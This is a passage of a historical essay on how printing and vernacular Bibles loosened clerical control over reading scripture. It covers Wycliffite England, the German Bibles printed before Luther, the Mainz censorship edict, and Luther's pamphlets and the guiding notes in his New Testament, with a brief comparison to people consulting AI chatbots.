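# What the printing press and vernacular scripture teach about the sudden loss of gatekeepers

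## Who interpreted scripture before print, and what printing changed

Around 1450, most people in Western Europe knew the Bible through the clergy, who read it in Latin and explained it in sermons. By 1700, many people, especially in the Protestant north, could read it at home in their own language. This change came from printing with movable type, which Johannes Gutenberg introduced in Mainz in the 1450s, and from the spread of vernacular Bibles, written in everyday languages such as German or English. The Reformation took place in the same period, with Protestant churches breaking with Rome after 1517, as did a series of wars in which religion played a large part. Historians disagree about how much of this followed from the new access to scripture. A similar question arises today, since many people now ask AI systems questions they once took to a priest, a doctor or a teacher.

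A gatekeeper is a person or institution that controls who has access to a text or who may interpret it. These powers are separate, and in 1450 the church controlled interpretation much more firmly than it controlled copies.

### Control of meaning around 1450

The Western church used the Vulgate, a Latin Bible. In northern Europe its most familiar form came from Paris, whose university was the centre of theological authority in the medieval West. According to *The Medieval Bible* (2017), scribes produced these "Paris Bibles" in large numbers and in pocket formats, for students and preachers. A travelling friar could therefore carry the text that the Paris theologians lectured on.

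Popes, bishops, regional church councils, university theologians and inquisitors all had a say in what lay people might read, and they did not always agree. The church historian François, in *Vernacular Bible Reading in Late Medieval and Early Modern Europe*, finds no central Roman policy on vernacular Bibles, let alone a general ban. A case from 1199 shows what did concern the authorities. The bishop of Metz complained to Pope Innocent III about groups in his diocese who met to discuss the Bible in French translation and to preach from it. Innocent objected to secret meetings where people debated scripture freely and to preaching without the church's approval, but he did not condemn the translations. His reply entered canon law in 1234, and later opponents of vernacular Bibles cited it as a prohibition for the whole church, which Innocent had never intended.

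English bishops drew a similar distinction two centuries later. English paraphrases of parts of the Bible had circulated without prohibition, but the authorities acted when followers of the Oxford theologian John Wycliffe translated the complete, "naked" text for a broad readership and taught that scripture was sufficient by itself. After a synod at Oxford in 1407–09, Archbishop Thomas Arundel required a bishop's or provincial council's approval for any new translation. In 1417 Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris, asked the Council of Constance to forbid vernacular Bible reading everywhere. The council issued no such ban, but the Paris theology faculty kept Gerson's position and returned to it when new translations appeared in the next century.

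Vernacular Bibles circulated in much of Europe well before 1517. In *The book of the people*, the Reformation historian Thomas Kaufmann (2017) calls it a kind of self-contradiction that the church hierarchy guarded the clergy's privilege of interpretation while translations circulated among the laity.

### What lay people already had

Lay people, then, had some access to the Bible before print. *Lay Readings of the Bible in Early Modern Europe* (Ardissino and Boillet, 2020) describes how, in the earlier Middle Ages, most of them encountered it through homilies, mystery plays (public dramas on biblical subjects) and books that told the stories mostly through pictures. From the thirteenth century, lay religious associations gave ordinary townspeople a more active part in church life, and demand for texts in their own languages grew as well.

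Much of what they read would not count as a Bible today. François lists psalters, which people used to prepare for or follow services, and collections of the Epistle and Gospel passages for each Sunday Mass. "History Bibles" gave the narrative parts with extra, sometimes apocryphal, material. There were also lives of Jesus, and postils, in which the commentary could crowd out the text. Groups read such books aloud, so a single copy served many people who could not read. This mattered because literacy was low. *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (Baten and van Zanden, 2008) estimates that average literacy in Western Europe was slightly under 10 percent in 1500. The usual evidence for literacy is only the ability to sign one's name.

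Some of the clergy who interpreted scripture for others needed help themselves. Pierre Desrey of Troyes published a set of postils in the early 1490s, with the Mass readings in Latin and long explanations in French. He wrote in the prologue that he meant them for priests and preachers who lacked a thorough education. The book went through about eight editions by 1521.

Lay people had plenty of biblical material, but someone else had selected, arranged or explained most of it. The complete text without commentary was harder to get, and permission to explain it in public was even harder to get.

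### How printing worked

Gutenberg's type was a greater advance than his press. A craftsman cut a raised letter into hard metal and used it to make a mould, or matrix, from which he could cast as many copies of the letter as he liked. A compositor arranged the pieces into a page, and pressmen inked it and printed many sheets. After the run, the compositor took the page apart and reused the type.

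Printing lowered the cost of each additional copy. A scribe's hundredth copy takes as much labour as the first. A printer pays a large sum, F, to set the book, and then a small sum, c, for each copy's paper and press work. Each copy in a run of n therefore costs F/n + c, which falls as the run gets longer. Our World in Data, a site that gathers long-run statistics, reports an example that Eisenstein (discussed below) took from Florence in 1483. The Ripoli press charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. At those rates, the press was cheaper from the fourth copy on, and about 340 times cheaper over the full run. This comparison covers only one job, and only the cost of duplicating the text. Buyers saw a smaller saving, with the real price of books in the Netherlands falling about fivefold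 between 1460 and 1550.

The same arithmetic made printing a risky trade. Scribes often worked to order, but a printer had to pay for type, paper and wages before he knew whether anyone would buy. Gutenberg lost his workshop to a creditor. Printers therefore settled in towns, where the customers were, and chose texts they expected to sell, without needing a bishop or theology faculty to commission them. The economic historian Johan Fourie notes in *What is an Incunabulum?* that within a few decades there were presses in more than two hundred European cities.

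Printing did not look like a threat at first. Gutenberg's major project, finished around 1455 in about 180 copies, was the Latin Vulgate, the church's own text. In *The End of Print*, the historian James Clark writes, "The new books looked the same as the old." He argues that only the pace and scale of the presses' output were new.

### How many books

The standard estimates of that scale come from Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009). The figures in the table are from Tentotwo's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (2011), which reproduces those estimates.

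| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million (from 1454) |
| 16th | no estimate | 217 million |
| 17th | no estimate | 532 million |

Manuscript estimates for the ten centuries from 500 to 1500 add up to about 10.9 million, and printers passed that total in under fifty years.

The numbers are less certain than they look. For manuscripts, Buringh and Van Zanden applied many corrections for region and period to a sample of surviving volumes. For print, they counted editions in library catalogues and multiplied by an average print run, which they assumed rose from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500. They made no allowance for editions that have vanished completely, and they regard the results as low estimates. They also counted only books of more than 49 pages, which excludes the short pamphlets of the Reformation.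 Fourie gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years. The assumed print run alone can account for much of such a gap. With some 30,000 known editions from before 1501, an average of 420 copies gives the lower total, while 670 gives Fourie's.

Neither figure changes the order of magnitude. But demand for books predated the press. Manuscript output nearly doubled between the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and Buringh and Van Zanden find that universities and lay people already dominated the book market in the later Middle Ages. Output grew faster after print. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates from the same data that output doubled every 104 years before print and every 43 years after it, though it warns that the manuscript side of the comparison is weak.

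### What did print itself do?

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print spread texts more widely and made copies more reliable. The accuracy of a manuscript depended on its scribe, whereas the copies of a printed edition agreed closely enough for scholars in distant cities to discuss the same page. A printed list of errata, for example, is useful only if everyone's copy has the same mistakes. Print also preserved texts. A work with hundreds of copies was unlikely to disappear, and later scholars could correct it, where earlier ones had spent their effort recovering scattered fragments. Eisenstein called this preservation "fixity" and considered it "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning", in a passage that the website A Working Library reproduces.

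In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian of science Adrian Johns attacked the idea that print by itself made texts fixed. Piracy and plagiarism were rife in early modern England. Worden's *Pens and Heads* summarizes Johns's argument that a reader could not tell from a title page whether the named author would have accepted responsibility for the contents. Johns held that texts became stable and credible only through "printing put to use in particular ways", and that this took work. His examples include the Royal Society, the London scientific body of the 1660s. Whiki's reading notes, *Johns 1998*, describe its procedures. Selected fellows read a new book and reported on it to a meeting. The Society could then enter the discovery in a register with the discoverer's name and the date, a practice it borrowed from the guild of London printers and booksellers. Readers who trusted a scientific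 report were trusting that procedure, and the manners of the gentlemen who ran it, at least as much as they were trusting print.

Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002. In *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Eisenstein (2002) found more agreement between them than reviewers had reported. But she accused Johns of skipping over centuries and conflating the first printing shops of the fifteenth century with the industrial printing of the nineteenth. She insisted that a major transformation has consequences whether or not historians attend to them. In his reply, *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, Johns (2002) granted that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history and said he wished to supplement her book, not replace it. He still thought her approach had faults that would be hard to repair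 from within. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes both sides at length.

Neither Eisenstein nor Johns has clearly won the argument. Worden thinks Eisenstein made her claims less forcefully than Johns implies, and Peter Stallybrass accepts many of the criticisms but thinks print's revolutionary effects were even stronger than she proposed. Eisenstein's case is strong on the quantity and survival of texts, but Johns seems more convincing on whether readers could trust them. A press reproduces misprints as faithfully as correct readings, and a buyer can't tell them apart from the page alone. Johns (2006), reviewing the work of the bibliographer David McKitterick, notes that by the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries readers were anxious about how much error the presses were multiplying.

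Neither historian focused on ordinary Bible readers, either. Eisenstein wrote mainly about Latin-reading professional elites, and Johns's richest evidence concerns science and the book trade in seventeenth-century London. Identical wording let a weaver and a bishop point to the same verse, but neither book can do much to settle whether they would agree on its meaning.

Most general ideas about print and the Reformation come from Germany in Luther's first public years, when his supporters dominated the presses. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, compared publishing across Europe and found that regions organised their book trades in radically different ways, some of which helped controversial writing while others hindered it. France differed from the German pattern in almost every respect. Pettegree and Hall conclude that the supposed natural affinity between print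 and Protestantism is questionable. A result from Wittenberg or Augsburg therefore needs checking against England, France or Spain before anyone treats it as an effect of printing itself.

### Disintermediation

Disintermediation is the removal of a go-between, here the interpreter between a reader and an authoritative source. It required more than printing. People also needed a text in a language they understood, at a price they could afford, and some reason to think that their own reading counted. A Latin Bible from Gutenberg's shop, kept in a monastery, left every interpreter in place. Even when these conditions were met, the removal was seldom complete, because translators still chose the words and printers decided which books to print.

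The term also fits someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed verse or a medical symptom without consulting a minister or a doctor. Chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot composes an interpretation on request, whereas a printed Bible gave its owner the same text to interpret as his neighbour.

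The cases from 1450 to 1700 bear on three questions. The first is whether violent conflict increased when the old interpreters lost control, and whether the new access to scripture contributed to it or was only used in quarrels that had other causes. The second is whether false texts and false readings spread further than before, and how long they lasted after being corrected. The third is whether churches and governments lost their hold on interpretation for good or rebuilt it by other means.

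## Vernacular Bibles before Luther

Martin Luther's German New Testament appeared in 1522, during a revolt against the church, so studying those years alone can't separate the effects of translation from those of printing. Two earlier cases partly do. England had a complete Bible in English from the 1380s, about ninety years before it had a printing press. German readers could buy a complete printed Bible in German from 1466, half a century before Luther's quarrel with Rome began.

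### England: a translation without a press

Historians call the English text the Wycliffite Bible and call the followers of Wycliffe who promoted it Lollards. The historian Andrew Gow writes in *The Contested History of a Book* that this Bible was read at Oxford, by clerks, and by burgesses and nobles in the towns.

The rules that Archbishop Arundel drafted in 1407 and issued in 1409 required approval for new translations. Hudson explains in *The First Complete English Bible* that they also covered copies already in circulation, which the authorities were to confiscate unless the local bishop had approved both the text and its owner. A nobleman could therefore lawfully own a book that would be evidence of heresy if a glover had it.

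Arundel told the pope that the "pestilent and wretched" Wycliffe had used the translation as one of his means of attacking the faith. He also traced part of the unrest of the period to Wycliffite writings, according to *Thomas Arundel's Constitutions and the Condemnation of Wycliffe's Vernacular Translations (1382-1415)*. His quarrel was with the people behind the book and the people reading it. Mary Dove notes in an article for the British Academy that opponents of the translation never criticised any particular passage. A century later, Sir Thomas More took it for granted that Wycliffe had corrupted the text on purpose.

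More than 250 manuscripts of the Wycliffite Bible survive, far more than of any other work in Middle English. *The Courtly and Commercial Art of the Wycliffite Bible*, a study of their decoration, finds that nearly half are illuminated, many by the most prominent artists of their day. This would be unlikely if the trade had been secret. According to François, some copies became acceptable to orthodox readers because they left out the Wycliffite prologue and marginal notes, and included the Old Testament readings from the Mass and a table for finding each reading. An owner could use such a copy to follow the service.

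Historians disagree about what the rules were and how well they worked. Gow thinks they ended the trade in English Bibles, and he knows of no new copies from the rest of the century. Kelly argues in *The Middle English Bible* that the council never banned translation and that copying continued at a great rate. Kelly also argues that the translation began as an orthodox project at Oxford, which the Lollards later tried to claim as their own. Hudson does see a prohibition, but also finds that copies kept circulating among both orthodox owners and Lollards. Kelly's account of the origins is harder to accept, because the Lollards cited many precedents for an English Bible but never an existing complete translation, which would have been the best precedent.

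The rules did make owners careful. Before the Reformation, most did not write their names in their copies, which may be one reason an older survey that Gow cites could identify only four lay owners of English biblical books between 1399 and 1474. After printing reached England, nobody there printed an English Bible while the rules were in force.

### The German Bibles, 1466 to 1522

Johann Mentelin of Strasbourg printed the first German Bible in 1466. Bavarikon's *Biblia, deutsch* describes it as a small edition without pictures, set from a fourteenth-century translation. Historians usually count eighteen complete editions before Luther's New Testament, fourteen in High German and four in Low German, the language of the north. Some lists are shorter, such as the seventeen in Bridwell Library's *German Bible. Strasbourg, c. 1466*. Juhász surveys all eighteen in *The Printed Bible and Its Reformation*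 and finds that eleven appeared before Luther was born in 1483. Half of the eighteen came from Augsburg.

Printers competed to improve their Bibles. In the 1470s Jodokus Pflanzmann of Augsburg added 73 illustrations and advertised a text corrected against the Latin. Two Cologne editions of about 1478 had explanatory notes in German, drawn from the medieval commentator Nicholas of Lyra. Anton Koberger's Nuremberg edition of 1483 had 109 woodcuts, which his shop coloured. Libraries hold 271 copies or fragments of Koberger's edition, about as many as survive from the whole Wycliffite tradition. Gow cites an estimate that the German and Dutch editions printed in the Empire by 1519 totalled about 20,000 copies.

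The first known buyers were well off. According to Find.Bible's *The High German Mentelin Bible*, Hektor Mülich, a merchant and city councillor in Augsburg, and his wife Ottilia Conzelmann bought a copy on 27 June 1466 and recorded the price in it. Gow finds that complete Bibles usually belonged to rich townspeople, nobles and religious houses. The record is uneven, since many of the townspeople's surviving books lasted only because someone gave them to a convent, and cheaper copies kept at home were more likely to wear out.

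Mülich's note supplies the first price below, and Gow collects the others.

| Item | Price in gulden |
|---|---|
| Mentelin's Bible, unbound, 1466 | 12 |
| Printed Bible at Venice, late Middle Ages | about 7 to 16 |
| Fourteenth-century manuscript Bible on parchment, 1493 | 4 |
| One manuscript History Bible | 0.5 |
| Luther's New Testament, 1522 | 0.5 |
| Luther's complete Bible, uncoloured, 1534 | just under 2.5 |
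| A fattened ox, 1493 | 3 |
| A university teacher's pay for a year | about 100 |

A master carpenter in Luther's day earned about one gulden a week. Mülich's Bible would have cost him twelve weeks' wages, not including the binding. Parts of the Bible were easier to obtain. Juhász counts ninety German editions of the Gospels and Sunday readings and some fourteen Psalters before 1522. A collection of readings printed at Lübeck in 1492 includes a rebuke to people who spent their money on finery when they could buy such books for very little.

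### The Archbishop of Mainz and the translators

Berthold of Henneberg became Archbishop of Mainz, the city of Gutenberg's press, in 1484. On 22 March 1485 he issued a censorship edict, which Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* describes as the first for a whole archdiocese since the invention of printing. Berthold called printing a divine art that vain and greedy men were abusing. He argued that German was too poor a language to express what Greek and Latin authors had written about the faith, so translators had to invent words or distort the sense. He also asked how uneducated men and women could pick out the true meaning of scripture when scholars disputed so much of it.

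Berthold responded with an edict that barred anyone from translating a work on any subject into German, or buying or selling such a translation, until university examiners at Mainz or Erfurt had approved it. Offenders faced excommunication, confiscation and a fine. Berthold also asked Frankfurt's city council to have one or two scholars inspect the books on sale at its fair. The Bishop of Würzburg had the edict printed in May 1485 and ordered his clergy to read it from the pulpit. Berthold confirmed the edict on 4 January 1486, and Free Speech History's *First censorship of the press* dates his censorship commission to the same year.

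The authorities in Würzburg had recent reason to be nervous. In 1476 a young shepherd and musician named Hans Böhm had threatened the clergy with divine punishment and promised an end to taxes and class distinctions. He allegedly drew crowds of up to 40,000 before the authorities burned him at the stake. In Kawohl's account, though, Böhm appealed to his own divine revelation, and the printed Bible plays no part.

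Gow thinks the edict may have kept German Bibles from being printed in Mainz but had little effect elsewhere, and the list of editions supports him. Johann Grüninger finished a German Bible in Strasbourg on 2 May 1485, less than six weeks after Berthold signed the edict, and four more followed in Augsburg by 1518. Both cities lay in dioceses under Mainz. None of the German Bibles printed before 1522 had a church licence, although a Latin Bible printed at Cologne in 1479 did. Printing did slow, from eleven editions in the seventeen years to 1483 to seven in the next four decades. Censorship may have contributed, but so may the fact that Koberger's large edition was already on the market.

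Popes took up the same method. History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship* describes a 1501 bull ordering archbishops, including the archbishop of Mainz, to forbid printing without their permission.

### Was the Bible a forbidden book?

Luther said in 1538 that thirty years earlier nobody had read the Bible, and that he had never seen one himself by the age of twenty. Later Protestants turned such remarks into a story that he freed a book the church had locked away, which Gow calls a legend. He notes that Lutheran scholars were already cataloguing the earlier German Bibles in the eighteenth century, but that their work was forgotten after the Second World War, partly because historians distrusted or could not find German books printed in the Nazi period. English experience also reinforced the legend, because English Protestants had lived under real restrictions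 and their historians tended to assume the Continent had them too.

The historian Sabrina Corbellini reached similar conclusions for other countries. Her project at Groningen, summarised in *Challenging the Paradigms* (Corbellini and colleagues, 2013), traced Bible reading among people with families and ordinary jobs in Italy, France and the Low Countries. *Reading, Writing, and Collecting*, her work on Italy, describes lay people who copied, collected and passed on translations as well as reading them. *Who were the readers of the Middle Ages?* (Te Winkel, 2022) reports Corbellini's view that the period's reputation for illiteracy owes more to prejudice than to fact.

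Gow and Corbellini have refuted the idea of a general ban on vernacular Bibles. It is less certain how many people read them. The estimated literacy rate of under 10 percent in 1500 limits how large the Bible-reading public could have been, even allowing for reading aloud. Gow admits that he has lists of individual owners among German townspeople but no statistics, and Corbellini's project did not cover Germany. François adds that church authorities were suspicious of lay reading wherever dissenters claimed the Bible supported them.

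Defenders of Luther's importance reply that the older German Bibles were expensive, stiffly translated and contained no call to judge the church. On price, Gow answers that Luther's New Testament was only about a quarter of the Bible, so it cost about half as much as the four-gulden manuscript for the same amount of text. But buyers had to pay the full price of a book, however much text it contained, and Luther's complete Bible of 1534 cost about a fifth of what Mülich had paid. The objection about price is therefore right for complete Bibles but not for the cheap collections of Sunday readings.

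Gow sees no sign that buyers before 1522 found the German of these Bibles stilted, and he cites nineteenth-century comparisons in which many of Luther's passages closely resemble Koberger's. But at least one printer in the 1470s, Pflanzmann, evidently thought his customers wanted something easier to read. In his title, which Juhász quotes, he said he had removed the strange and unintelligible words of the first printed Bibles.

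The third point is the strongest. Publishers of these books told people to read humbly and within the church. An editor at Cologne advised readers to ask the Holy Spirit for understanding. A collection of Gospel readings from Basel in 1514 recommended reading aloud at the family table, but warned that owning the book excused nobody from the sermon. Some readers drew bolder conclusions. Ulrich Surgant, in a manual for preachers first printed in 1503, advised them to say that they were giving only the meaning of the Gospel's words, because a listener who had read another translation at home might object, "In my book it is different from what the preacher says". In 1515 a preacher complained of people who said they could interpret scripture for themselves and needed neither church nor pope. So this idea was circulating before Luther published anything against Rome. But it had no well-known leader,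 and Juhász argues that without Luther's fame one more partial translation would have attracted little attention in 1522.

### What follows from the two cases

Access to the text did not by itself overturn the church's authority. Germans bought printed Bibles for fifty years while bishops kept their offices and most readers, as far as anyone can tell, kept going to Mass. The English church also kept its authority, with a harsher policy and no presses to control.

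That refutes the claim that access is sufficient, but leaves open whether access helped. Kaufmann does not regard the earlier Bibles as the cause of the Reformation, but he counts among its decisive factors the spread of Bibles to lay people while the clergy guarded interpretation. Gow borrows the nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke's remark that only dry wood catches fire at once, and suggests that decades of Bible reading had helped make people receptive to the Reformation.

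England and Germany also differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. England was a centralised kingdom, whereas the Empire was divided into cities and territories where one archbishop's order was easy to ignore. Opponents linked the English translation with a condemned theologian, while the first German printer used an old text with no such association. The two cases are several decades apart.

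François dates the first complete Czech Bible to the 1350s and 1360s. In Bohemia, the followers of the preacher Jan Hus read the Bible in Czech and fought the Hussite wars in the 1420s, long before anyone printed it there. The future Pope Pius II, who visited in 1451, thought that simple women among them knew the Bible better than Italian priests did. But the wars began after the Council of Constance condemned Hus and he was burned at the stake, and the movement was also a national one, so the translation was not the only cause. Italian printers issued two competing translations in 1471 and nine more editions before 1500. By the estimates Gow cites, about 13,000 complete Italian Bibles had been printed by 1519, but Italy stayed Catholic.

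## Luther's pamphlets and German New Testament, 1517 to 1525

Germans had been buying Bibles in their own language for half a century before a public quarrel broke out over who had the right to interpret them. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, wrote ninety-five theses against the sale of indulgences, grants by which the church remitted punishment for sin. He wrote in Latin, for other scholars, and at first circulated the theses privately. Printed editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel (Rubin, *Printing and Protestants*, 2012). Within three years, townspeople could buy Luther's writings in German for about the price of a hen.

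### From Latin theses to German pamphlets

In *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (1994), the historian Mark Edwards counted the known printings of Luther's works in German-speaking lands, excluding his Bible translations.

| Year | Printings of works by Luther | Share in German |
|---|---|---|
| 1517 | 6 | 33% |
| 1518 | 87 | 47% |
| 1519 | 170 | 63% |
| 1520 | 275 | 85% |
| 1521 | 174 | 78% |
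| 1522 | 248 | 95% |
| 1523 | 390 | 89% |
| 1524 | 232 | 91% |
| 1525 | 237 | 89% |

Most of these were pamphlets. An average pamphlet of the time had about 32 small pages and no hard cover, though more than half had fewer than 16. Hans-Joachim Köhler, who led a project at Tübingen to collect them, put the average price at around eight pence, a third of a journeyman's daily wage. A pedlar could hide a bundle under his clothes when officials appeared.

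Pamphlets spread mainly because printers copied one another. Carting paper overland was expensive and there was no copyright, so a Strasbourg printer who saw demand for a Wittenberg sermon typeset and printed it himself. Up to 1525, printers reprinted each new work by Luther almost six times on average. This gained Luther readers, but he disliked the results. Bagchi's *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion* quotes a foreword of 1525 in which Luther told the printers that he could put up with their thefts if they did not ruin his books. He said they worked so fast that passages were missing, moved or uncorrected, and he no longer recognised his own writing. In 1524 he had begun to mark his authorised editions with woodcut emblems that were hard to copy.

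Many early buyers of Luther's pamphlets would not have thought of him as a rebel. Edwards found that the works by Luther printed in Strasbourg up to the middle of 1520 were mostly sermons and devotional works, on subjects such as marriage, confession and the Lord's Prayer. Luther's open attacks on the papacy reached Strasbourg's readers only later that year, when many of them already knew him as a pastor who took lay people seriously.

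Köhler estimated that German-speaking printers issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530. Nearly three-quarters of these editions, some 6.6 million copies, appeared from 1520 to 1526. Luther wrote about a fifth of all the pamphlets. From 1518 to 1525 his German works went through 1,465 printings, compared with 807 for the next seventeen reformers combined.

Luther's Catholic opponents published far less. Between 1518 and 1544, printers produced about five German printings of Luther for every one by a Catholic controversialist. More than half of the Catholic works were in Latin, and many churchmen thought it wrong to argue about doctrine in front of the common people. A Catholic who answered Luther in German conceded that the laity could follow the argument. Demand for Catholic works was also lower. In 1524 the Leipzig city council appealed to Duke Georg of Saxony, who had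 banned the reformers' books, saying that the town's printers were losing their livelihood and could not even give away their stock of Catholic works.

Bagchi points out that the counts rest on copies in libraries, and that earlier collectors may have kept Luther's pamphlets but not those by less famous authors. The Leipzig petition does not have this problem, although printers asking for relief had reason to exaggerate.

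### Who could read them

Only about 5 to 10 percent of people could read in the Holy Roman Empire, the federation of territories and cities that covered most of German-speaking Europe. Edwards uses the lower figure. He estimates that perhaps 30 percent of men in the towns could read, but no more than a tenth of the population lived in towns. This low literacy is the main objection to treating the Reformation as an effect of print.

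The number of pamphlets is compatible with low literacy, though one objection is that so many copies must have had more readers. Edwards estimates that a little over six million copies circulated during Luther's career, or one for every two people in the Empire. He calculates that this is twenty for each literate person and suggests that historians may need to rethink their estimates of literacy. But if 5 percent of people could read, half a copy per person comes to ten per reader. Even if all six million had appeared in the seven peak years, each reader would have had to buy fewer than two a year on average.

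Robert Scribner, a historian of popular religion in Reformation Germany, argued that most people met the new ideas through speech and images. They heard sermons, tavern arguments, public debates, plays and songs, and they saw woodcuts. He saw this as a reason to doubt that print had caused the Reformation, and Rubin lists him among the sceptics.

Yet much of this talk began with print. In *Karsthans*, a popular dialogue, the peasant hero has his son read books to him. In Basel's taverns, people preached impromptu sermons out of books. Pedlars attracted buyers by reciting titles or singing short verses about the contents. The *Passional of Christ and Antichrist* set Lucas Cranach's woodcuts of Christ's life against scenes of papal luxury, so viewers could get the point from the pictures. Preachers could reach more people. Mattheus Zell of Strasbourg wrote in 1523 that he was printing what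 he had already taught to more than three thousand people. *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) cites Scribner's work for the point that preachers who drew on pamphlets magnified the effect of print.

Print and speech therefore spread the Reformation together, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them. But a weaver who heard Luther's ideas from a preacher still depended on someone else to select and explain them, so the loss of gatekeepers was only partial. Scribner collected biographical data on 176 Protestant preachers active up to about 1550. They were exceptionally well educated, as the leading men of the old clergy had been, though more than 40 percent came from artisan or poor families.

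### Scripture alone and the priesthood of all believers

Two of Luther's principles gave lay people a reason to trust their own reading of scripture, which earlier German Bibles had not done. The first, *sola scriptura* (scripture alone), was that the Bible is the highest authority in matters of faith. In 1521 the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the Empire's rulers, ordered Luther to retract his books. He answered that popes and councils had often erred and contradicted themselves, and that only scripture or clear reasons could change his mind.

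Luther's opponents also accepted the Bible as the church's foundation, but they disagreed with him about who should decide when learned people read it differently. Catholics gave the final word to the pope, a general council or both. Luther held that scripture interprets itself. Edwards argues that in practice people interpreted it and disagreed.

The second principle was the priesthood of all believers, Luther's teaching that faith and baptism give every Christian the same spiritual standing and that priests differ only in the office they hold. In *To the Christian Nobility of the German Nation* (1520), he used this idea against the pope's claim to be the sole judge of scripture's meaning. The principle did not make everyone a minister. One anonymous defender of Luther explained that priests were the appointed servants of the laity, but that lay people could not appoint or dismiss them at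 will. Some readers took the principle further. Bagchi notes that women and manual workers cited it to justify writing their own pamphlets.

*Sola scriptura* was discussed more widely than the priesthood of all believers. Köhler analysed a sample of 356 pamphlets by authors on both sides and found that about two-thirds dealt with *sola scriptura*, more than with any other issue. Edwards found that the defenders of Luther whose work was printed in Strasbourg in 1521 and 1522 agreed that scripture alone should decide, that the papacy was a tyranny, and that human laws had no place in religion. Only a minority of them took up the priesthood of all believers.

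Most of these supporters also misunderstood Luther on the subject he cared about most, even though his own books were on sale in their town. He taught that nobody can fulfil God's law, and that its purpose is to show people their need for forgiveness, which they receive through faith. Several of his defenders thought he wanted to replace the church's man-made rules with the "divine law" of the Bible and have Christians obey it. The rebels of 1525 made a similar appeal to scripture in their Twelve Articles. Luther's German New Testament was in part an attempt to correct his supporters' misunderstanding.

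### The interpreter inside the New Testament

A Wittenberg printer issued Luther's German New Testament in September 1522, in an unusually large run of 3,000 to 5,000 copies. It sold out, and a second edition followed in December. Edwards counts about 43 editions by the end of 1525. At a cautious average of 2,000 copies each, that makes at least 86,000 copies, more than four times the estimate Gow cites for all the German and Dutch Bibles printed in the Empire before 1520. The book was still expensive. An unbound copy of the first edition would have cost a maid at Vienna's city hospital four months' wages.

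Luther wrote in the preface to his German New Testament that the book should really appear without a preface and speak for itself. But "wild interpretations", he explained, had left people unable to tell law from gospel, so the simple reader needed instruction. He described the gospel as a promise that faith in Christ saves, not a book of rules, and warned readers not to "make a Moses out of Christ". Good works, he wrote, followed from faith and could not earn salvation.

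Luther also told readers which books mattered most. He called John's Gospel, Paul's letters (above all Romans) and the first letter of Peter the "true kernel and marrow". He preferred John to the other three Gospels because it had more of Christ's preaching and fewer miracles. He dismissed James, which says that works justify a person, as "a true letter of straw". The table of contents reinforced the ranking by numbering twenty-three books and then, below a gap, listing Hebrews, James, Jude and Revelation without numbers.

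Romans had a preface of eleven large pages, while most other books had a page or less. In that preface Luther defined the words a reader would need, such as law, sin, grace and faith, and explained how not to understand them. Edwards counted 298 marginal notes on 401 pages, and 42 percent of the notes dealt with law and gospel, faith and works, or related themes. Romans averaged two and a half notes per page, while Revelation had just one in fifty pages.

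The translation also guided the reader. In Romans 3:28, Paul says that faith makes a person righteous, apart from the works of the law. Luther wrote "alone through faith", although neither the Greek nor the Latin has a word for "alone". In 1530 he defended the addition as necessary for good German. He may have been right about the style, but the word also settled the central dispute with Rome in his favour. A reader without Greek or Latin could not know that he had added it.

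Hieronymus Emser, Duke Georg's chaplain, published a long criticism of Luther's New Testament in 1523, after the duke had ordered his subjects to hand over their copies. He objected that in Romans 3:23 Luther had put "they are all sinners" where Paul wrote that all have sinned. This mattered to Emser because he believed that baptism and the other sacraments took sin away, whereas Luther held that sin remained in the baptised. He also attacked the notes, including one in which Luther said that works fulfil "not a tittle of the law". Emser wanted readers to trust the church's explanation of scripture over Luther's, but both men assumed that ordinary people needed one.

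The illustrations also attacked the papacy. In three of the woodcuts for Revelation, the dragon and the whore of Babylon wore the pope's triple crown. After Duke Georg and others complained, the printer cut away the upper two crowns for the December edition, but just under a quarter of the editions up to 1525 showed the full triple crown.

The notes in the earlier Cologne Bibles had come from an accepted medieval authority, whereas Luther used his to turn readers against the church's teaching. Many buyers could not tell that the notes were Luther's. Of the 37 editions printed outside Wittenberg, only two seem to have named him as the translator. The Edict of Worms had banned his works, and a book without his name could also sell to loyal Catholics.

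It is hard to measure how well this guidance worked. Holm Zerener examined 681 German pamphlets published from 1522 to 1525 to see which translation the pamphleteers used when they quoted the New Testament. In 1522, 23 percent used Luther's, and by 1525, 77 percent did, including some of his Catholic opponents. Bernd Moeller read 32 printed summaries of sermons by reformers across the Empire and found the main elements of Luther's teaching on faith and works in all of them. Pamphleteers who quoted the translation had presumably seen the notes as well, but preachers could have learned the same doctrine from Luther's other works. Editions also differed in how they presented the notes. Johann Schott of Strasbourg gathered them on separate leaves in 1523, and a year later his competitor Wolfgang Köpfel left them out of the book and sold them as a booklet.

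Luther challenged the pope's control over the interpretation of scripture and immediately took on some of the work of guiding readers himself. He later relied more on catechisms to do this.

### Did printing presses make cities Protestant?

None of this proves that the Reformation needed the press. Cities with presses were also larger, richer and better educated, and any of these differences might have made them more or less open to Luther. Without adjusting for these differences, the 756 European cities in Rubin's data were less likely to be Protestant in 1600 if they had a press by 1500 (30 percent) than if they did not (35 percent).

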